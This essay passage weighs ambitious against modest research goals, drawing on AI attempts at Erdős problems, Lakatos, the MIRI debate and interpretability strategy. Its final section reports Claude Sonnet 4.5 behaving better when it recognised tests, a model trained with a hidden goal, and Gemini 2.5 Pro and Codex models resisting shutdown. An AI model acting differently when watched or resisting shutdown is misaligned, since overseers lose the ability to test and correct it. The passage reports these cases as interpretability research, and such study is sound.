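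The comparison still has limits, because Hughes chooses its investigators for their promise, and its selectors may know things that a publication record does not show. If they are good at spotting people whose best work is about to appear, those people's output will improve after the appointment whatever the funding terms. Hughes investigators also receive prestige and generous support, so the study cannot isolate the effect of patience. And a paper with few citations is a mild failure, since the project at least produced a paper.

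Even if patience caused all of the improvement, the result would apply to established scientists of exceptional ability who were holding back good ideas. A funder who offered the same terms to everybody might get more failures without the same increase in successes. Foster and colleagues nevertheless recommend this kind of funding to encourage originality, along with job security that does not depend on early output.

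### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

None of these studies has a complete count of failures, largely because research projects are expensive, slow and easy to abandon quietly. AI systems can now attempt some research problems for a few hundred dollars, and anyone who runs the attempts can count them all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a test in September. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still unsolved in August and that he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

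Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* why the list was fixed beforehand, quoting the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Because all 68 outcomes were known, they could estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, at $300 an attempt and a success rate of about 3%. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate. If one treats the 68 as a random sample of similar problems, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the price between $3,000 and about $80,000.

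Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and Adamczewski and Bloom had assumed prices about half the real ones. They therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded Astra's disproof of a third conjecture in the same run, which cost $405. None of these figures includes the cost of developing the model.

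#### What cheap attempts change

The fewer resources an attempt takes, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify it. In the five-year example, the ambitious plan needs a 6.7% chance to break even. If an attempt at the same prize took a thousandth of the resources, it would need only a 0.0067% chance, or about one in 15,000. A goal that is very unlikely to be reached on any one attempt can therefore stop being a bad bet if attempts take fewer resources, even if the prize and the chance of success stay the same.

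Cheap attempts also reduce the need to choose among problems. A mathematician with one career has to guess which famous problem she might solve, but someone with $20,000 can try all 68. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 87%. But the attempts are not fully independent. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a single insight might conceivably settle all seven. The attempts also share the weaknesses of the model used for all of them.

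An average of 3% can be misleading. After further attempts with larger budgets, Astra had solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
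| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. A few problems were easy for this model, it could solve a few others some of the time, and most were beyond it at these budgets. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the successes would have been spread over many more problems. Trying every problem once is a good way to find the easy ones. After that, each further failure on a problem is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail too, but not a conclusive one, since Astra failed on problems 548 and 571 in the original run and solved them later.

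Problem 1 had been open since 1931. It asks how small the largest member of a set of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved the conjecture, in one case after 27 hours of work. A researcher taking an outside view, or estimating a project's chances from the record of similar ones, would have counted about ninety years of failure against the problem. That record was a poor guide to a new method because it consisted of human attempts.

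Records of AI attempts can go out of date even faster. Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone, using any method and at any cost, so they can't be compared directly with September's success rate of 2 in 68. But they show that many of the problems Astra failed to solve for $300 could be solved.

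#### Why answers that can be checked are a special case

A low success rate is tolerable only if someone can tell the successes from the failures. The Erdős test requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. The checking program also rejects proofs that assume their own conclusion or replace the conjecture with an easier one. The 66 failures therefore cost money for computing but took up no mathematician's time, and the two successes were not in doubt.

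Suppose instead that the model had written 68 plausible proofs in ordinary prose, two of them correct, and that expert referees wrongly accepted just 2% of the bad ones. On average they would accept the two good proofs and about 1.3 bad ones, so about 40% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If refereeing cost $1,000 per proof, the cost of a correct one would rise from about $10,000 to $44,000. Refereeing takes a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which thirty experts reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three reading each.

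Automatic checking has drawbacks even in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test. The test also has a strict threshold, so a proof that one of the conjectures implies a famous unsolved problem would score nothing, even though it would greatly interest mathematicians.

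Most research has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A biologist with a thousand computer-generated explanations of a disease still has to run experiments to find out which are right, and the experiments may cost as much as they always did. The extra ideas could even make matters worse, if people spend so long examining bad ones that they have less time for good ones.

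Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them. Erdős and others had already posed all 68 problems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should state is often much harder than proving them. A researcher who chooses an ambitious goal often has to formulate the problem herself before a person or computer can check an answer.

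## Whether taking on an unlikely goal shows overconfidence

Anyone who takes on an ambitious goal will probably fail to reach it. Critics therefore tend to suspect the people who choose such goals of thinking too well of their own chances. As an argument, the charge runs:

1. Whoever takes on a goal implies that she will probably reach it.
2. The record of similar attempts shows that she probably won't.
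3. So she believes something against the evidence.

If both premises are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid. But the premise about what she implies is false of many researchers, and whether the premise about the record is true depends on which attempts count as similar.

### Working on an idea and believing in it

The researcher with five years is a counterexample to the first premise. Her ambitious plan has only a 5% chance of success, but with a test after one year and no deadline, it is worth 5.4 units, compared with 4.0 for the modest plan. She can therefore choose the ambitious plan while believing that she will almost certainly fail, without contradicting herself.

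A researcher can pursue an idea without believing that it will succeed, as chemists do when they try guesswork. In his work on "the economy of research", which he began in the 1870s, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that someone choosing which hypothesis to test should consider the resources a test requires as well as the chance that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a biologist has two rival explanations of a result. One has a 60% chance of being right and takes a year to test, while the other has a 10% chance and takes a week. If she starts with the likelier one, she needs 52.4 weeks on average to find the right explanation or rule out both. If she starts with the unlikely one, she needs 47.8. So she should test the unlikely explanation first, and doing so wouldn't suggest that she believes it.

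Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) similarly distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. A scientist may accept an old theory because it has solved the most problems, and work on a newer rival because it has recently been solving problems faster.

But researchers often defend their ideas with more conviction than merely pursuing them seems to require. Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), calls this attitude endorsement and argues that it can be rational to endorse a theory one doesn't believe, because inquiry benefits from committed advocates for different theories. If he is right, a researcher's zeal is weak evidence of what she believes. Overconfidence is then harder to detect, because someone who endorses an idea she gives a 5% chance may sound the same as someone who is certain of it.

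The critic can repair the first premise. A researcher who chooses by expected value does imply that her chance of success is at least the break-even chance, which is 2.5% in the example, and she is overconfident if the evidence puts her chance lower. This charge is fairer but much harder to prove. Even forty failures in forty similar attempts would not settle it. That would happen about 13% of the time if each attempt had a 5% chance of success and about 36% of the time if each had a 2.5% chance, so the record would favour the critic by less than three to one.

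The charge of overconfidence does apply to a researcher who says she will probably succeed at an unlikely goal. Her claim can be compared with the evidence, whatever her reasons for choosing the project.

### Staying with a failing programme

Pursuing an unlikely idea is easier to defend at the start than after years of bad results. Karl Popper thought honest thinkers say in advance what would make them give up a position, which is close to demanding a stopping test for theories. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, reports this view and argues that refuting a theory is not yet sufficient reason to reject it.

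One reason is that a test of a theory also relies on other assumptions. Lakatos imagines astronomers who use a radio telescope to plot the planets of a distant star and find that the positions don't fit their theory of gravity. The fault may lie in that theory or in the theory of radio optics they used to work out the positions. The observations show only that something has to change. Lakatos also points to Mercury, whose orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Scientists rejected that theory only when Einstein gave them a better one.

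Lakatos preferred to judge research programmes, which are series of theories that share the same central claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. In a 1971 paper, he wrote that it can be perfectly rational to play a risky game, but not to deceive oneself about the risk.

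This permission is reasonable because some programmes recover. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838. A second example is more awkward for Lakatos, who actively encouraged Peter Urbach's 1974 argument that the programme explaining differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people scored much higher than their parents or grandparents had, a difference that heredity could not explain, and the supposedly degenerating programme took the lead.

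Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's method forbids nothing if it permits scientists to continue with a degenerating programme. Requiring them to abandon it would end some programmes that would have recovered, but if they may carry on, he could see little difference between the method and "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops Feyerabend's political analogy by comparing the method to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos answered that philosophers should appraise programmes and leave the advice to others, which accepts the comparison more than it rebuts it. In his surviving letters to Feyerabend, he threatens to demolish him but gives no argument that would do it. Alan Musgrave, a former student, asked in *Method or Madness?* (1976) whether anyone could rescue the method from anarchism. The encyclopedia entry, which Musgrave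 co-wrote, still calls this an open problem.

 

The best reply is that a judgement that binds no individual can still guide a field. The ten chemists did best when a few of them worked on the less promising method, so a chemist who stays with it breaks no rule. But a funder that gave a degenerating programme the same share as a thriving one would ignore the difference between them. Feyerabend could answer that stingy funders also end programmes that would have recovered. They do, but generous funders can't avoid this either, because money spent on one failing programme can't go to another that might also have recovered.

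A scientist can meet Lakatos's condition by openly admitting her programme's poor record and still be overconfident, if she thinks without good reason that she will be the exception.

### The dispute over MIRI's chances

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, was for years the main home of agent foundations. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, which would be far more capable than people and reliably act for their good. He and others had argued that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. In 2013 Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), who was considering where to donate, asked on LessWrong, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* He wanted to know what the estimate was based on and what would count as success.

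Yudkowsky's main reason was that hardly anyone else was doing the work. He argued that people would expect funded researchers to make progress if this were an ordinary mathematical problem, and that being important doesn't make a problem harder. A commenter, Furcas, replied that he doubted MIRI would succeed, though he didn't question its progress, because it was racing against people with the easier task of building powerful AI of any kind. Being 80% of the way there when they finished would be no use. Another commenter, roystgnr, observed that the lack of competitors showed only that MIRI's work would not be redundant, not that anyone could solve the problem.

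When Furcas pressed him, Yudkowsky said that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something apparently impossible. "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded," he wrote. He called his attitude "heroic epistemology". Someone with this attitude stops asking whether they are the sort of person who succeeds and keeps working on the hardest part of the problem, because that work teaches them enough to notice opportunities. If MIRI eventually succeeded by an unforeseen route, it might find that route only because it had spent years on another that failed.

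The possibility of finding another route is a good reason to raise the estimate, but not to go without one. Suppose the planned route has a 1% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 5% chance that the work will reveal a second route, which would succeed 40% of the time. The total chance is then about 3%, three times the estimate from the plan alone. Waiting for success before estimating the probability is a worse idea, because only people who succeeded would make an estimate.

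The most searching criticism came from Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI. He thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that "medium" was a big overestimate, but that MIRI was still worth funding. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and that this is no reason to close them. Governments had spent over $100 million on tracking asteroids, although the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about 1 in 100 million a year. By that standard, a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe on the same scale would be worth trillions of dollars, and MIRI could deserve its budget with a far smaller chance.

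Shulman wanted evidence that set MIRI apart from other talented teams. Confidence could not provide it, because entrepreneurs who fail are overconfident too. The evidence would have to be very strong, because MIRI would need to make several basic discoveries and combine them before the rest of the world built dangerous AI. Suppose one in a thousand comparable teams would succeed. To raise the estimate for MIRI to 10%, the evidence would have to be about 111 times as likely to appear in a team that will succeed as in one that won't. High intelligence and hard work are much weaker evidence, because plenty of failed teams have both.

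He also listed things that could make MIRI's work irrelevant even if it went well. AI might be too far off, MIRI's approach might not apply to the AI that people built, and the research might do harm by speeding up AI in general. If MIRI needed favourable answers to four such questions, each with an independent 50% chance, its overall chance of success would be at most about 6%. Shulman found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's opinions on so many separate questions all pointed towards a larger role for MIRI.

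Wei Dai, another participant, objected more to the reasoning than to the number. He accepted multiplying a small probability by a large value, but only after subtracting the possible harm, and he thought MIRI's research might bring dangerous AI closer. He also worried that Yudkowsky had invented the theory of knowledge he was using to defend his course of action, and that few others had examined it. Yudkowsky answered that he was not the one innovating, and that the new idea was the demand that people have a "hero license" before they try anything important.

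### Which record to judge by

Taking an outside view requires choosing a reference class, the set of past attempts one treats as similar. Hurford's thread contains several candidates for MIRI. Yudkowsky compared MIRI with mathematicians paid to work on a neglected problem, who usually make some progress. Wei Dai compared Yudkowsky with philosophers who believe they have found the right answer to a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom have been wrong. Both comparisons capture something about MIRI but lead to very different estimates. Even a long and accurate record of past attempts can mislead when the method changes, as happened with Erdős's first problem.

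Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, attacks the outside view in an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he was starting a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction. A masked stranger, evidently Yudkowsky from 2014, says the story will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website, attract at least 15 million page views, and lead a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to attend workshops at MIRI. The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of doing at least that well at about 10%. A character called Pat Modesto is appalled and puts it at 0.1%, which he considers extremely generous.

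Yudkowsky complains that critics can always find a reference class that predicts failure. He also dislikes Pat's reminder that being wrong feels like being right. One can say this as easily to people who are right as to people who are wrong, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

Pat's estimate is higher than it looks, however. Only one story in 500,000 can be the most reviewed, so 0.1% is 500 times the base rate for that part of the outcome. (The comparison is rough, because the story could have done equally well in other ways.) Pat has therefore allowed a good deal for the author's talent, and the two of them disagree only about how much to allow.

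On its own, the story's success favours the 10% estimate over one of 0.1% by a hundred to one. But Yudkowsky wrote both parts of the conversation after he knew the outcome, and people hear about the story because it did well. Suppose 1,000 writers each claim a 10% chance when the true chance is 0.1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that writer could publish the same dialogue. To check the claims, somebody would have to count all the writers who made them. If the 10% were accurate, about a hundred of the 1,000 would succeed.

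Shulman had made a similar point in 2013. He reminded Yudkowsky that the fan fiction was one of several attempts to spread his ideas, and that most of those attempts had used time and money without producing results. He also listed earlier AI and software projects. When Yudkowsky cited a start-up whose success a colleague had correctly predicted, Shulman answered that he had heard that colleague praise many people and projects, most of which had not done as well.

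Gregory Lewis defends the other side in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). By epistemic modesty he means giving one's own judgement no extra weight just because it is one's own. On this view, a researcher should move a long way towards the opinion of equally able and well-informed people who disagree with her. Lewis also distinguishes how an idea looks to her from what she concludes after allowing for everybody else's opinion. This distinction helps answer Yudkowsky's worry that modest people will never attempt anything difficult, because a researcher can investigate an idea that looks to her like a 10% chance while telling a funder that 1% is probably nearer the truth.

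The researcher can be modest and still use evidence about particular people. One participant in the 2013 dispute had known Mark Zuckerberg at college and, before Facebook existed, considered him the most promising entrepreneur he knew, based on his intelligence, ambition and past achievements. She can start from a base rate and adjust it for such evidence. She can check her judgment by asking whether she would make the same adjustment for a stranger with the same record. She should also allow for the optimizer's curse if she chose her project because its estimate was the highest.

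### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI produced some new mathematics, including a 2016 theory of logical induction, which describes how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But in its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that a set of research directions begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its separate work on agent foundations continued.

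MIRI made the larger change in January 2024, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. The agent foundations team left the organisation later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

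MIRI has not built Friendly AI and says it no longer expects research to solve the problem in time. Even if this counts as a failure, it is only weak evidence against the original estimate. Suppose someone in 2013 thought MIRI's chance of success was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Failure was 90% likely on the first estimate and 99% likely on the second, so after the failure she should still put about 48% of her confidence in the first. If "medium" meant a 50% chance, the failure is stronger evidence, but someone who began equally divided between 50% and 1% should still put about a third of her confidence in 50%.

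They could have learned more from results along the way. During the 2013 dispute, Yudkowsky asked what achievement would change Shulman's mind. Shulman's answer was two advances as important as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, a mathematical way of representing causes and effects. He also suggested that independent experts compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of similarly qualified researchers. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of ideas that lacked overwhelming evidence, and he didn't expect to win them over before the end of the world. He may have been right about academics, but without a judge they both accepted, neither man could show that the other was wrong.

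MIRI's change of strategy also doesn't show that agent foundations was mathematically hopeless. MIRI's stated worry was that research would not succeed quickly enough, and a team can run out of time even when it is on the right track. MIRI deserves some credit by Lakatos's standard for telling its supporters that a favoured line of work had failed.

### Whether hard projects need inflated confidence

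People often defend overconfidence as a practical necessity. Anna Salamon, who worked closely with MIRI, recalled in the 2013 thread that Yudkowsky had said roughly that it would be hard to do first-rate research on such problems while estimating a 1% chance of success. Shulman remembered him making the stronger claim that he needed to believe in success to work productively. Yudkowsky denied it, and Salamon agreed that he had never openly endorsed holding false beliefs.

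The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul examine this question in *Grit* (2019). People often give up a long project because setbacks make them lose confidence that they will succeed. Setbacks are often evidence that they won't, so persevering may require some resistance to evidence. Morton and Paul conclude that many cases of this resistance are irrational but some are not, depending partly on the person's usual circumstances.

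Some resistance to discouraging evidence makes sense. Suppose a researcher judges each month of her ambitious project good or bad. Each month independently has a 50% chance of being bad if the project is going to succeed, and a 75% chance if it is going to fail. Two bad months in a row are discouraging, but about 91% of the projects that will succeed have such a run in the first year, as do nearly all of those that will fail. A researcher who gave up at the first such run would therefore abandon almost every project that would have succeeded.

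She does better to wait until the end of the year and stop if nine or more months were bad. That rule ends 65% of the doomed projects and only 7% of the good ones. It gives her plan an expected value of about 4.8 units, compared with 4.0 for the modest plan. She has to ignore her bad months until the year ends, but she never has to overestimate her chance of success.

The rule would fail if she inflated her confidence. Suppose she keeps her spirits up by telling herself that the chance is 50% instead of 5%, and then has nine or more bad months. The correct estimate falls to about 0.6%, so four more years on the project are worth about 0.35 units and she should switch to modest projects worth 3.2. But her inflated estimate falls only to about 10%, which makes the four years seem worth 6.1 units. She carries on, and if she believes her own figures, she will think she has taken the evidence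 into account.

Setting a date to reconsider can give a researcher much of the persistence that people expect from overconfidence. But some researchers might produce nothing unless they believed they would succeed, and a false belief that raised their true chance of success from 0.5% to 5% would be worth a lot to them. Still, as Shulman said of entrepreneurs, motivating people doesn't make overconfidence accurate or give anyone else a reason to share it. A researcher who needs such a belief should let someone with a more realistic view of her chances decide when she stops.

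### What would be a fault

A researcher can fairly be criticised for refusing to estimate her chances at all. Yudkowsky argued that donors could compare how plausibly different efforts would lead to a good outcome without putting an absolute number on any of them. That is enough for choosing between two attempts at the same goal, but a researcher choosing between an ambitious plan and a modest one needs to estimate her actual chance of success. In the five-year example, she has to know whether it is above or below 2.5%. Salamon likewise thought such estimates were useful to people deciding among several ways of reducing the risk from AI.

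Yudkowsky was understandably reluctant to answer because he thought the question forced people to appear arrogant. Salamon agreed it was unfortunate that people can't comfortably claim a high chance of success in public, even when they have good grounds. However, a researcher can make an estimate without publishing it, and a range such as 1% to 10% is better than no estimate. Yudkowsky found the discussion much less annoying once Shulman listed other things donors could fund.

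Another fault is to begin without a stopping test. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, suggested that people should sometimes try unproven things mainly to find out whether they are possible. Someone who does this expects to drop the project if it isn't working, but if she cannot say what "not working" would look like, she has no way to find out. The test must also be specific because, as with Lakatos's radio astronomers, she can nearly always blame a bad result on something other than her main idea. She should therefore decide beforehand which excuses she will not accept. For example, she might agree to stop if she hasn't proved a certain lemma by December, even if a collaborator leaves in the meantime. Stopping would not commit her to thinking the idea false, since pursuing an idea is separate from believing it.

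Changing the definition of success after the fact would also be a fault. When Hurford asked what success meant for MIRI, Yudkowsky said that the obvious meaning was actually building Friendly AI. He added that he would not consider his life wasted if others used MIRI's work, or if history showed in some general way that MIRI had mattered. It is fine to name a lesser success in advance, but each meaning needs its own estimate. If MIRI had, for example, a 40% chance of mattering and a 1% chance of building Friendly AI, a donor who heard only that its chance of success was "medium" could easily have thought this meant its chance of building Friendly AI.

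The definition can also drift without anyone intending to deceive. Lakatos thought this had happened to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to explain how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. More and more of the problems Carnap solved were ones his own earlier attempts had created. Lakatos accepted a change of problem as long as the new one was more interesting and important than the old. A researcher is a poor judge of this after years of work, so she could ask people with no stake in the project whether they want the result, as they probably would with the IceCube team's accidental supernova detector.

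## The dispute over full or partial understanding of neural networks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that, after years of work, it had given up its goal of working out completely how neural networks produce their answers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues instead for pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for AI safety and using whatever partial knowledge of a network helps to solve them. Later that week, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal, ambitious interpretability, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The two sides agree on much about what existing methods can do, but they disagree about which goal to pursue next.

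### What a complete explanation would be

A neural network is a very long calculation whose constants, called parameters, are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every parameter and every intermediate result, or activation, but reading these numbers explains the network's behaviour about as well as reading machine code explains a program. Complete reverse-engineering would recover something like a program's design. Researchers would identify the network's features, the concepts it represents, and its circuits, the groups of components that compute some features from others. The work would be complete when researchers could explain everything that affects the output.

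This matters for safety because behaviour can mislead. A model with a hidden goal may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so its test results may be identical to those of a harmless model even though their computations differ. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda recalls the old hope of explaining a model so fully that one could be certain it contained no deception. He now considers this too narrow a reason for doing interpretability. That certainty would also require explaining the whole network, since an explanation of 90% of it cannot rule out deception in the other 10%.

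### What a year of sparse autoencoders taught

One obstacle is superposition. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It approximates each activation *x*, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

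*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*s are the directions in the dictionary, and the *f*s measure how strongly each direction is present. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ), where λ sets the penalty for using many directions at once. This penalty makes most of the *f*s zero for any given activation. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

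The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this method. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce activations with a given number of directions, and the accuracy improved. A perfect reproduction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one, and the team could not tell what a smaller error showed about what autoencoders could do. Looking back, the team thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make networks interpretable.

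The team learned more by making predictions about particular uses. It had expected a classifier built from an autoencoder's features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget information. However, they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a given person or thing. Nanda says the method works well for researchers who don't know what they are looking for, but worse than simpler tools when they already have a concept in mind.

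These results count against only one method, which is not enough to make the case against complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind adds that the approximation error shows no sign of disappearing, and that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. The new concepts could be encouraging, since there is evidently more structure to find. The team suspects that networks have an understandable part that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It also mentions the difficulty of self-repair, in which other components may compensate when a researcher disables one, and the experiment then understates what the disabled component did.

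### Proxy tasks and the audit of Sonnet 4.5

The team concluded from this experience that researchers need proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success is evidence of progress toward a goal that cannot be measured directly. Here the goal concerns future AI systems, which nobody can study yet. To choose a task, the team asks whether success on it would make them believe the goal was closer, and reducing an autoencoder's error would not.

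The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model's release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They recorded Sonnet's activations for a prompt describing a test and another describing a conversation with a real user, and took the difference. When they subtracted that difference during the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

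The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet's internals. They needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort. But subtracting a direction can have side effects, so the result is a little less conclusive than it looks. If the direction also represented something about ethical behaviour, removing it could have caused misbehaviour that Sonnet would not otherwise have shown. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. One check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. A direction could pass this check and still mix two concepts, which only a better understanding of it would reveal.

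Proxy tasks can also mislead when conditions change. Suppose a lie detector catches 95% of the lies that a model first admits in its written reasoning, and 5% of the rest. On a benchmark where the model admits nine lies in ten, the detector catches 86% of all lies. If a later model admits only one lie in ten, the detector catches 14%. The DeepMind team gives a similar example and tells researchers to keep looking for ways they could do well on the proxy task without making progress toward their goal.

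Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which is that interpretability methods need a lot of resources and, on proxy tasks, compete with methods that ignore a network's insides. The work that continues is then whatever performed best, whether or not it explained anything. The DeepMind team replies that a task can test understanding itself. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. This reply is good in principle, but the team admits that some of the successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search through the training documents, which is close to what Yogesh feared.

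In the talk, Nanda bluntly calls the older pursuit of near-complete understanding useless, but he is speaking of the Sonnet audit. In its post, the team says that complete reverse-engineering should be one bet among several and might succeed with enough time and investment. It doesn't call ambitious work useless or ask anyone to stop, but it says the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with a pragmatic approach. That depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work, as it did for Kitcher's chemists, and the team concedes that it finds this hard to judge.

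### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the picture she builds from them may be wrong. With a debugger she can look at the program's state directly, and may immediately find that several of her assumptions were false. Gao thinks a full understanding of networks would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour.

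His other reason is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety technique works can better predict when it will stop working. A case in the DeepMind post supports him. The team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation of Gemini's behaviour was convincing and took little effort to find. But Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team can't examine those models, so it can only guess why.

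Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. To test a feature, researchers can write an explanation of when it activates, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and put the predictions in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the network should work as well as before. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it and see whether the network still does the task. On the strictest versions of such tests, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve, and proposes moving from weaker tests to stronger ones. For now, researchers have to rely on the weaker tests, because a test on which every method scores zero cannot show which is closest to passing. DeepMind's question about how much a better score is worth for autoencoders therefore applies to these weaker tests too.

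Gao reports a large improvement. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model works out which person in a sentence receives something. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another main type of component. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, some 250 times fewer. The comparison favours the new work, though, because his team trained new models to have few connections, whereas the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that his methods will extend to existing models. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, next.

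#### Whether the goal is attainable

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. Gao could aim instead for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. The commenter argues that this would still require accounting for the whole network, since being sure of an answer means showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. Gao could then settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but the commenter asks why that work should be called ambitious.

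The objection is a strong argument against expecting certainty, but a weaker one against doing the research. An engineer can have good grounds for trusting a bridge without knowing the position of every atom in it, and a goal can be worth pursuing for what researchers achieve on the way. The commenter likes most of the work Gao describes and thinks much of it more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. But if researchers can hope only for a more reliable answer, they should not value the project as though it could guarantee that a model is safe.

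### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected to its whole way of choosing projects. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how each project will be useful within ten years steers people away from such contributions. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before they had the theories.

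Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions before it did, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes in small steps. He argued that anyone who thinks small steps can succeed should therefore generally favour them. Nanda broadly agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thinks modest methods can greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a major new theory might reduce it further or waste a lot of time.

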